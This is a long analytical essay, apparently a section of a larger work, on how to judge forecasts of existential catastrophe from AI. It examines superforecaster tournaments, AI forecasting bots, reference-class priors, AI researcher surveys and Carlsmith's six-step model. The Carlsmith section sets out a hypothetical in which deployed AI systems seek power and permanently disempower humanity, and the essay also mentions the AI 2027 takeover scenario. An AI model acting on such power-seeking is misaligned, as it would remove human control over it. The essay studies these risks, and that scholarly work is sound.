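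*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* uses this reasoning to dismiss the failed predictions, and credits Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom with the name "anthropic shadow" for the way our own survival hides past dangers from us. But the historian could instead reason that her own survival seems to favour a low risk by about 23 to 1, because far more of the safer worlds survive (970 against 42). Whether people may treat their own survival as evidence in this way is disputed. Alexey Turchin reviews the arguments against the anthropic shadow and concludes that they limit its power without completely disproving it. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would likewise count slightly against Ana's 10% only if the people alive then may treat their survival as evidence.

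Even on the more generous view, survival is the evidence of low risk, and the predictors' record adds nothing to it. The historian would learn as much about past dangers if nobody had predicted any of them. Nor can she tell from survival whether the people who warned of extinction had reasoned well.

The selection effect is much weaker for disasters that leave most people alive. If a famine killed a tenth of humanity, plenty of people would survive to record it, so a forecaster who predicted one that never came can be marked wrong in the ordinary way. A reader could score predictions of famines, pandemics and nuclear wars without this problem. But he would then be grading Ana by how well people forecast disasters that they expect someone to survive.

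## Whether accuracy on settled questions carries over to unprecedented ones

One of the six invented records for Ana's forecast was the record of people with high scores. A reader should use it only if accuracy on settled questions carries over to questions unlike them. Otherwise, her tournament results are no reason to trust her 10%. Researchers have been collecting evidence about forecasting skill since the 1980s, but nearly all of it comes from questions that were settled within a few years.

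### Skill at forecasting world affairs

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and he wondered what made them experts. He collected checkable forecasts from them and reported in a 2005 book that the analysts had been about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

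Tetlock later found people who did much better, in forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency. These superforecasters are rare, but according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, they consistently beat even the combined forecasts of a crowd. People who had just been lucky would have fallen back towards the average. The skill also seems to extend to some unfamiliar tasks. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a preprint that Tetlock co-wrote, reports that superforecasters were well calibrated on elections, economic output and pandemics, and also when predicting the outcomes of simulations of complex societies.

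The time horizons were short, however. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as well as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but Ana is looking 74 years ahead, or about 27,000 days. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would save many lives even if the gains extended only one to five years ahead.

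### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered up to 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

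According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side.

They also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when they wouldn't soon be proved wrong. Another possible explanation is that people who think the danger lies decades away have no reason to make extreme forecasts about next year. On either explanation, short-range questions are a poor way to decide between the two sides, because both expected roughly the same outcomes.

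### Thirty-eight questions with known answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* explains that educated members of the public did far worse.

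On AI the groups did differ. Both underestimated how fast it would improve, but the superforecasters did so by more. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models (in mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and in the International Mathematical Olympiad:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
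| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Each row favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would hold only if the outcomes were independent.

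The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts about two other technologies, so the experts' better forecasts about AI don't show that they understood technology better in general. The experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the true figure was $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps experts expect rapid progress in whatever they study, and the AI experts happened to work in a field that progressed rapidly.

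Being right about AI progress would also do little to settle the argument about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster gives a 0.38% chance of extinction and thinks it can happen only if AI first outperforms people at nearly all work, which she considers 80% likely by 2100. If she became certain that such AI would arrive by then but changed nothing else, her estimate would rise to 0.38/0.8, or about 0.48%. It would reach 3% this way only if she had initially thought such AI about 13% likely. Learning that it would come early might also make her more worried, since there would be more years in which things could go wrong. But most of the gap between 0.38% and 3% is probably about what would happen once such systems existed, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

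The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the rest.

This finding shows only that the reader can't learn from accurate forecasters' record which way to move his own estimate of the chance of extinction. They may still be better at estimating that chance, but the finding can't settle this because nobody knows the right answer. The test could also have missed a modest relationship. If the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.2, and half of the variation in people's scores on 38 questions is luck, the expected correlation in the data is about 0.14. With 169 people, the test would find a significant correlation less than half the time.

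A simpler result counts more strongly against relying on short-range accuracy. Individual participants failed to beat two rules that need no judgement, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. The success of the trend rule is mildly encouraging for Ana, since she got her 0.8 by extending a trend. But the no-change rule can never predict the first event of its kind. It would give every kind of extinction a 0% chance, and its accuracy over three years is no reason to believe that.

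Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides a second test of whether accuracy goes with a particular view of the long run. It analyzes a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI, who forecast AI progress over the following year. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts for five benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems, were about as accurate as those of people who expected such machines later (*p* = 0.39), so one year of results couldn't show which group was right about the next ten.

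The same survey shows how calibration can change between closely related questions. Participants could give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on the combined revenue of three AI companies. Everyone was forecasting the same revenue figure, so the misses amount to a single surprise, but the forecasts came from the same people and covered the same industry and year as the benchmark forecasts.

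### Too slow and too fast

Other forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel of several hundred experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast amounted to about two problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Several earlier models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different ones.

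A later survey gave a similar result. The panel forecast the length of the longest software task, measured by the time an expert needs, that an AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May the evaluation group METR added a model from Anthropic at 3.1 hours. The median expert on the same panel gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists.

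*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. Published in April 2025, it is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its timeline was similar to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. They wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. In early 2026 they compared its predictions for 2025 with events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace.

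The expert panel was thus too cautious and the scenario too bold, but a closer look at the predictions makes the contrast less tidy:

| Question | Source of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | expert panel | 14% | at least 33% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding), mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | survey of 421 people | 88% | 80.9% |
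| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | survey of 421 people | 62% | 82% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | *AI 2027* | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | survey of 421 people | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The survey's median was too high for one benchmark and too low for another. *AI 2027* was too high on coding and slightly too low on revenue. The error depends on the question as well as the method, so nobody could correct these forecasts by assuming that one method always overestimates and another always underestimates.

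The 65% figure also depends on how the graders grouped the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so the graders averaged within each category before combining the categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. On the length of coding tasks, progress was at 104% of the pace in the scenario's underlying model but 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

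*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* then uses the 65% to revise the scenario's later dates. If progress continues at that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This revision is sensible, but it assumes that early errors about benchmarks and revenue are a guide to later errors about something that has never happened. A commenter on the post also remarked that nobody can grade "the model was aligned", meaning that it would do what people want, until something goes wrong.

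### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward people for forecasts that nobody can check in time. The organizers divide forecasters with strong records into independent groups and ask each person to predict another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and aim for the truth, the best way to predict that median is to do the same.

Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster's reward, less the cost of her effort, as

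−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*).

Here *f* is her forecast, θ is the true value and *f̄* is the average forecast of the others. α measures how much she cares about the truth, π is the prize for agreement, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of her effort *e*. More effort gives her a more precise estimate of θ. In the model, her own estimate is also her best guess at the others' average, so she can do no better than report it. A larger π gives her a reason to put in more effort.

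The model assumes that everybody's information is unbiased. Suppose instead that it is all centred on θ + *b*, where *b* is an error that everyone shares and nobody suspects. Their forecasts will cluster around θ + *b*, and they will collect the same prizes for agreement as before. A bigger prize would make their estimate more precise without correcting *b*.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities less than a month ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The accuracy group could win prizes for accurate forecasts, and the reciprocal group could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters. The organizers told the control group that they would not score its forecasts. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control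 group. The accuracy and reciprocal groups' results were statistically indistinguishable (*p* = 0.40), and both were better than the control group's. On a second measure, which used participants' full ranges instead of their central estimates, the accuracy group did better than the reciprocal group (−0.61 against −0.51, *p* = 0.03).

This is decent evidence that the prospect of reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on ordinary questions. It can't show that the method works for questions about 2100, because the experiment could measure accuracy only on questions with known answers. Applying the result to extinction assumes that it carries over to unprecedented questions, which is the point in doubt. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 policies against COVID-19. Their rankings converged and looked reasonable afterwards, but nobody could observe how many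 people would have died under policies that governments did not adopt.

The organizers must also decide whose forecasts people should predict. Ana's best answer on extinction would be 3% if she had to match the tournament's experts, and 0.38% if she had to match its superforecasters. A reader could not tell from either score whether her 10% was too high.

Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to mistake for questions about the world. The institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average expert's answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, the institute first reported this as the scenario's probability. It corrected the wording after readers objected.

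### Forecasters that can start again

Several companies now sell AI systems that forecast by searching the news, weighing what they find and producing a probability. The institute compares such systems with people on ForecastBench. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, explains that the benchmark keeps adding new questions because newer models may already have learned the answers to a fixed set of past ones. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the companies selling such systems. Harford gives the scores as 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people.

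Metaculus runs live contests between its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

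Such systems can be tested repeatedly under controlled conditions, which ought to please reliabilists. A developer can wipe a bot's memory and run it again on the same information, whereas Ana can't think about her question again as if for the first time. The developer can also change one article and see what happens to the forecast. Alston wanted psychologists to test people in much this way, to find out which process was at work. The developer can also hold fixed both the program and its settings, which Lyons thinks together define a process type.

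A bot tested on past events may have access to information about how they turned out. *AIA Forecaster* calls this foreknowledge bias and says that it often limits what fixed sets of questions can test. *AI forecasting in 2026* also casts doubt on claims of superhuman accuracy that rest on such tests. Live questions avoid the problem, but the developer has to wait for the answers.

Even a perfectly repeatable procedure can be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-range, with plenty of data, on topics like weather, sport and share prices. Questions that look further ahead and need more judgement were still pending. It adds that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, on different questions, with a statistical adjustment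 for difficulty. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but these points are facts about the test.

People already use the systems well outside that range. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* includes a question to one of them about how likely it is that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The system's forecast is 7%, on the grounds that several difficult things would all have to go right. This resembles Ana's reasoning, and there is no record yet of how accurate the system is on such chains of conditions over 14 years.

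The limited evidence suggests that good results don't carry over automatically. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which the same author wrote for Astral Codex Ten after talking with people at the institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if one party wins an election. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. They have improved since, but the people he spoke to were not willing to guess whether the systems had overtaken the average smart person. This is relevant to Ana's case because two of her three probabilities are conditional.

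### A test of transfer

Researchers could measure how quickly forecasting skill fades by scoring the same people or systems on questions that are less and less like the ones they are good at. They might begin with elections a few months away, then move on to questions five years ahead, and then to events of a kind that has never happened. Some forecasts of unprecedented events can be scored, because such events do sometimes happen. In 2022, for example, no AI system had reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad, but this has happened since. Researchers would have to list the possible firsts in advance, so that they count those that never happen as well as those that do.

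The evidence would favor transfer if the people who did best on the first set of questions kept most of their lead on the later ones and also beat simple rules that extend a trend or predict no change. It would count against transfer if their lead disappeared as soon as the subject or the time horizon changed, or if calibration changed greatly. For example, a system's 10% forecasts might come true 10% of the time for elections but 25% for new technologies.

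The results so far fit the view that accuracy carries over only in part. Forecasting skill clearly lasts from one set of geopolitical questions to the next, but it did not make superforecasters more accurate than the experts on AI. There is no evidence either way for forecasts about losing control of AI, because the questions scored so far were mostly about how capable the systems would become.

Some questions could also help decide between the two sides of the tournament before 2100. The next large batch resolves in 2030, and one question in it asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1. Even the first outcome would leave most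 of the disagreement about extinction unresolved.

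## Grading four methods of estimating AI catastrophe

If past accuracy is only a partial guide, readers also need to look for faults in the estimates themselves. Researchers have published estimates of AI risk using methods that resemble parts of Ana's. Some start from how often similar events have happened. Others multiply the probabilities of a series of steps, survey experts, or have forecasters compete and argue with one another. The results are not directly comparable, because their deadlines differ and some cover only extinction while others include any permanent loss of human control.

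### Priors from extinct animals and old inventions

In a 2023 memo, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI. He wanted a prior, a probability to start from before considering arguments specific to AI. His priors for AI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he combined them.

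One class consists of animals that had to cope with the arrival of a more intelligent species. About half of all megafauna species, such as mammoths, died out soon after people arrived. If AI is to people as people were to mammoths, the estimate is 50%. But people are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the others has driven another species to extinction. If the relevant event is the arrival of a great ape, he divides by eight and gets 6.25%. Dividing by 450, for all species of primate, gives 0.11%. The figures change again if he counts genera, the groups into which biologists sort species:

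| Unit counted | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |

The highest figure is about 600 times the lowest, although what happened to the mammoths is the same in every cell. Freitas-Groff must also decide how much of this damage an AI would do in fifty years. It would do almost none at the pace of a biological species, but it could do all of it if the damage depends on the amount of computation. He gives the two assumptions equal weight.

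Another class consists of inventions that once seemed threatening. None has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on a starting assumption about how likely that was. He starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which gives the next invention a 0.5/(*n* + 1) chance of causing extinction after *n* inventions that didn't. Seven broad categories of invention would give about 6%, and 81 separate inventions about 0.6%, close to the ends of his range for this class. A flat starting distribution would give 1/(*n* + 2) instead, or about 11% and 1.2%. So the estimate changes about tenfold depending on how finely someone divides the history of technology, and roughly doubles if they start with the flat distribution.

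He then averages the classes, giving more weight to those he finds more informative. The arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean about 0.03%. Two classes that give 10% and 0.001% illustrate the gap. Their arithmetic mean is about 5%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. If each class is equally likely to give the true frequency, a forecaster should expect the event about 5% of the time, so 5% has the best expected Brier score. Some forecasters use geometric means to pool different people's opinions, but that is a different task.

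Freitas-Groff defends reference classes by their track record, as a reliabilist would. He says that it seems best to approach a new problem with a method that has worked where people could observe the results, and that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in some reference class. His memo's method therefore belongs to a type with a good record, "starting from a base rate". But those forecasters mostly had close comparisons, such as past elections when forecasting the next one. His method also belongs to the type "starting from a base rate for something very different", for which nobody seems to have a record. The second type looks more relevant, since the closeness of the comparison is surely part of why base rates work.

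A reader can find some faults in the memo without any track record. Its reference classes for extinction include serious product defects, such as car recalls, which are hardly evidence about human extinction. Freitas-Groff gives such classes little weight and describes the exercise as rough. He also has a fair answer to the complaint that each side can pick the classes that suit it. The memo, he says, shows what a high or low estimate depends on. On his figures, the more weight people give to what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

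### A chain of six steps

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith published a report on the risk from AI systems that seek power. He divided the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps:

1. People become able to build advanced AI systems of the relevant kind.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
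4. Some deployed systems meet situations in which they seek power in harmful, high-impact ways.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

He estimated each step's probability given the ones before it and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. He later raised this to about 10%. Bates, who reworked the model in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, could not find a published account of which steps had changed.

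Small errors at each step can more than double the total. Six steps at 60% each give 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, and six at 70% give 11.8%. If the right figure for every step is 65%, a forecaster who is never more than five points out can end up anywhere between those two totals. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so three steps at 60% and three at 70% give 7.4%. But a forecaster who is generally too worried or too calm will tend to make all six errors in the same direction.

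Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a variant of the chain that assumes AGI (artificial general intelligence) has been invented and has no deadline. It also separates disasters caused by out-of-control AI from those that people order it to cause. These were the average answers:

| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 97.2% |
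| Aligned systems are much harder to build | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 44.2% |
| It meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 37.6% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 21.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 18.7% |

Bates argued that 18.7% is misleading because it ignores how uncertain each step is. He used a computer to pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiply the answers, repeating this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the products was 1.6%. About half were below 3%, and around 5% were at least 50%. One low answer makes the product small, and high answers at other steps cannot make up for it because no probability exceeds 100%.

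This correctly describes the spread of the products, but it is a poor reason to lower one's credence to 1.6%. When the answers for different steps are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the average answers. The simulation's arithmetic mean is therefore still 18.7%, apart from sampling error and minor adjustments to the data. Nearly all of the drop comes from switching to the geometric mean. If the true risk is 0.1% in half of all possible worlds and 40% in the other half, the geometric mean is 2%, but a catastrophe happens in about 20% of the worlds, so a forecaster who said 2% would be badly calibrated. Bates would rather emphasize that most of the simulated worlds have a low risk than rest his case on the 1.6%, and he adds that a pessimist could stress how dangerous the remaining worlds are.

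He also warns that the method fails if the steps are correlated. If one respondent gives 90% at every step and another gives 30%, the average answer is 60% throughout, and mixing their answers at random gives an arithmetic mean of 4.7%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 53% for the first and 0.07% for the second, which average 27%. Mixing the answers discards the fact that the first person thinks AI is dangerous for reasons that affect every step.

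The chain also leaves out some paths to catastrophe. The respondents' averages imply about a 27% chance (0.972 × 0.728 × 0.375) that aligned systems are much harder to build and somebody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task. Bates excludes these cases on purpose because he was estimating only the risk from AI that nobody controls. Many such attempts might fail, but an estimate of the total risk from AI would have to include something for them. Bates also assumes that people build only one AGI, although containing the first would not guarantee that they could contain a second.

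### Whether records on the steps add up to a record on the product

No catastrophe has tested Carlsmith's product, but its steps can be tested one at a time, provided that the later steps are tested in the right cases.

Suppose a forecaster assesses 200 two-step chains and gives each step a 50% chance. In 100 of the chains, each step actually has a 90% chance, and in the other 100, each has a 10% chance. The first step happens in 100 of the 200 chains. If someone tests the second step separately, by making the first happen in every chain, the second also happens in 100. The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated on both steps. She expects both to happen in 25% of the chains, or 50, but when nobody intervenes, both happen in 81 + 1 = 82.

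Scoring her on the second step only in the chains where the first step happened by itself would have revealed the error. There would be 100 such chains, and the second step would happen in 82 of them. If a forecaster is calibrated on each step among the cases that reach it, the products of her probabilities will also be right on average, because the share of cases that complete the chain is the product of the shares that pass each step.

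Carlsmith's chain has records of this kind only near its beginning. People can score forecasts of AI progress, which bear on the first step, but they have no set of cases in which AI systems sought power on a large scale and either did or didn't disempower humanity. A reader could use the record of other conditional forecasts, but would then have to show that those forecasts belong to the same relevant type. There also doesn't seem to be a scored collection of chains as long as this one.

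### A survey with a 10% response rate

Readers can't examine the reasoning behind most answers to a survey. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The results of the latest survey, held in December 2024, appeared in September 2026. For that survey, the team invited people at 19,874 email addresses who had published in six leading venues in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The team received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people invited by mistake.

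The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The question had no deadline. It also covered disempowerment, so the 10% is not the researchers' median estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

The low response rate leaves room for a large error. Over all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If only 40% of the people who didn't reply would have given at least 10%, the figure for everyone invited would be about 41%, and the median would fall below 10%. In the 2023 survey most groups responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but within a group, the people who replied may still differ from those who didn't in how much they worry about AI.

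The direction of any bias is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Those researchers may expect AI to turn out well, or to become powerful enough to be dangerous. The AI Impacts team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Interviewing insiders can introduce a different bias. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes published interviews with twelve current and former employees of three such companies. One put the chance of human extinction at about half and another at 10% or more. The organizers found the interviewees through their own contacts and say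 the sample is not representative.

A reliabilist must decide which process produced the survey's 10% before grading it. The process could be the reasoning of the individual respondents, which probably ranged from years of study to a moment's guess, or the team's procedure of inviting researchers, asking the question and taking the median. If the process type is "AI researchers' forecasts of AI milestones", there is some track record, though none of the milestones was a catastrophe and people disagree about how good the record is. *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, a news article reposted by Jimmys Post, reports that Katja Grace and her colleagues on the survey thought the 2016 version had done a "fairly good job" of forecasting milestones. Émile Torres, a critic, replied that many AI experts don't have a good track record.

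Evidentialists can ask what the respondents knew. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts. An expert who can train a model but has never considered why it might be hard to control is in Carl's position, and a reader with more evidence has little reason to adopt her estimate of 10%.

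### Answers that change with the question

The AI Impacts surveys are useful for testing stability, because the team asked about similar things in different words. In 2024 the median researcher gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the team asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. The definitions differ slightly, but the team doesn't know why the gap is as large as 56 years.

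The questions about catastrophe were more consistent. The average over all three versions was 18.2%, almost the same as the 18.3% for the main one. IFLScience quotes the team as saying that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, gave more than a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment. Yet only 38% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes of advanced AI, such as human extinction. This is odd, because extremely bad outcomes seem to be the broader category, so the second share should be at least as high as the first. Some respondents may not have thought of disempowerment as extremely bad, or may have been led to higher numbers by a question that described it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the disempowerment question.

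The answer format can matter as well as the wording. Someone who has to answer in whole percentages can't say 1 in 10,000, and must choose between 0% and 1%, which is 100 times too high. In his own survey, Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% because he needed to turn them into odds. He left 99.9% as it was, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than one who wrote 100%. He says this hardly affected his results, but for a risk near zero the same adjustment could account for most of the estimate.

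Rewording a question gives people no new evidence about AI, so evidentialists hold that it shouldn't change their credences. Reliabilists object because two different numbers can't both be the best credence. If people say 5% under one wording and 15% under another that means the same, at least one answer is five points or more from the best one. A reliabilist could reply that only one of the wordings belongs to the relevant type, and that answers to it may be well calibrated, but an evidentialist can't defend the difference this way because the evidence is the same under both wordings.

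Stability alone is not worth much, because a person who answers 10% to every question is perfectly stable. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an experiment that put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each. The paper's explanation is that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. Their agreement with the experts therefore adds little evidence beyond the experts' own answers.

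### Deliberation and shared evidence

After months of argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. An evidentialist should count the arguments in the tournament's favour, since participants had more evidence at the end than at the beginning. If a body of evidence supports only one credence, and the two groups now shared nearly all their evidence, at least one group had misjudged it. But the groups may have had different background knowledge that they could not easily put into words.

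Superforecasters do well on world affairs but did worse than the experts on AI progress, so the track record that applies to these forecasts depends on which type they belong to. Another plausible type is "forecasts made after months of discussion". To learn whether discussion improves accuracy, organizers would need to compare the same people's forecasts before and after discussion, on questions with known answers.

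Other projects combine a survey with deliberation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what others said. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if business continues as usual. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so these figures can't be compared with the tournament's.

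The separate figures do allow a test of coherence. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If a single event would cause all of them, the chance would be only 10%. A participant who accepts the separate figures should therefore be able to say where between those limits her overall estimate lies, and why.

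This study will also have a track record soon, because its forecasts run only to 2030. But if none of the 18 happened, that would be only modest evidence against the forecasts. If each risk had an independent 10% chance of happening, there would be a 15% chance that none would happen, and a higher chance if the risks were correlated.

### Why both sides care about these faults

Incoherence is a fault on every view discussed so far, but for different reasons. An evidentialist objects that incoherent credences can't all fit the same evidence. A reliabilist can show that they reduce accuracy whatever happens. If Ana gave 10% to a catastrophe and 95% to there being none, her squared errors would total 1.7125 with a catastrophe and 0.0125 without one. Moving to 7.5% and 92.5% would lower these totals to 1.7113 and 0.0113, so she can know that the change is an improvement without waiting until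 2100.

Evidentialists and reliabilists also agree that omitting paths to catastrophe is a fault. An evidentialist objects that the forecaster has ignored a possibility she has reason to take seriously. A reliabilist objects that people who routinely leave out paths will routinely give numbers that are too low. A reader who notices the omission knows to raise the estimate, but not by how much. Counting one step as two also makes the estimate too low, even if no path is left out, because the forecaster multiplies two separate guesses where she needs only one.

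Friedman and Zeckhauser, who have written about how intelligence analysts should express confidence, suggest also considering how widely reasonable opinions about a probability differ and how much new information might change the estimate.

A wide range of opinion puts a floor under the average error. If several people give credences *c*ᵢ with mean *c̄*, and the best credence is *s*, then

average of (*c*ᵢ − *s*)² = (*c̄* − *s*)² + variance of the *c*ᵢ.

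The first term on the right can't be negative, so the average error is at least the variance, whatever *s* is. If half of a group says 1% and half says 40%, the minimum average error is 0.038. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. This spread gives a reliabilist a reason to give the type "answering this survey" a low grade before the outcome is known. But the minimum applies only to the group's average error, and one member may be exactly right. Her defender can avoid the low grade by choosing a narrower type.

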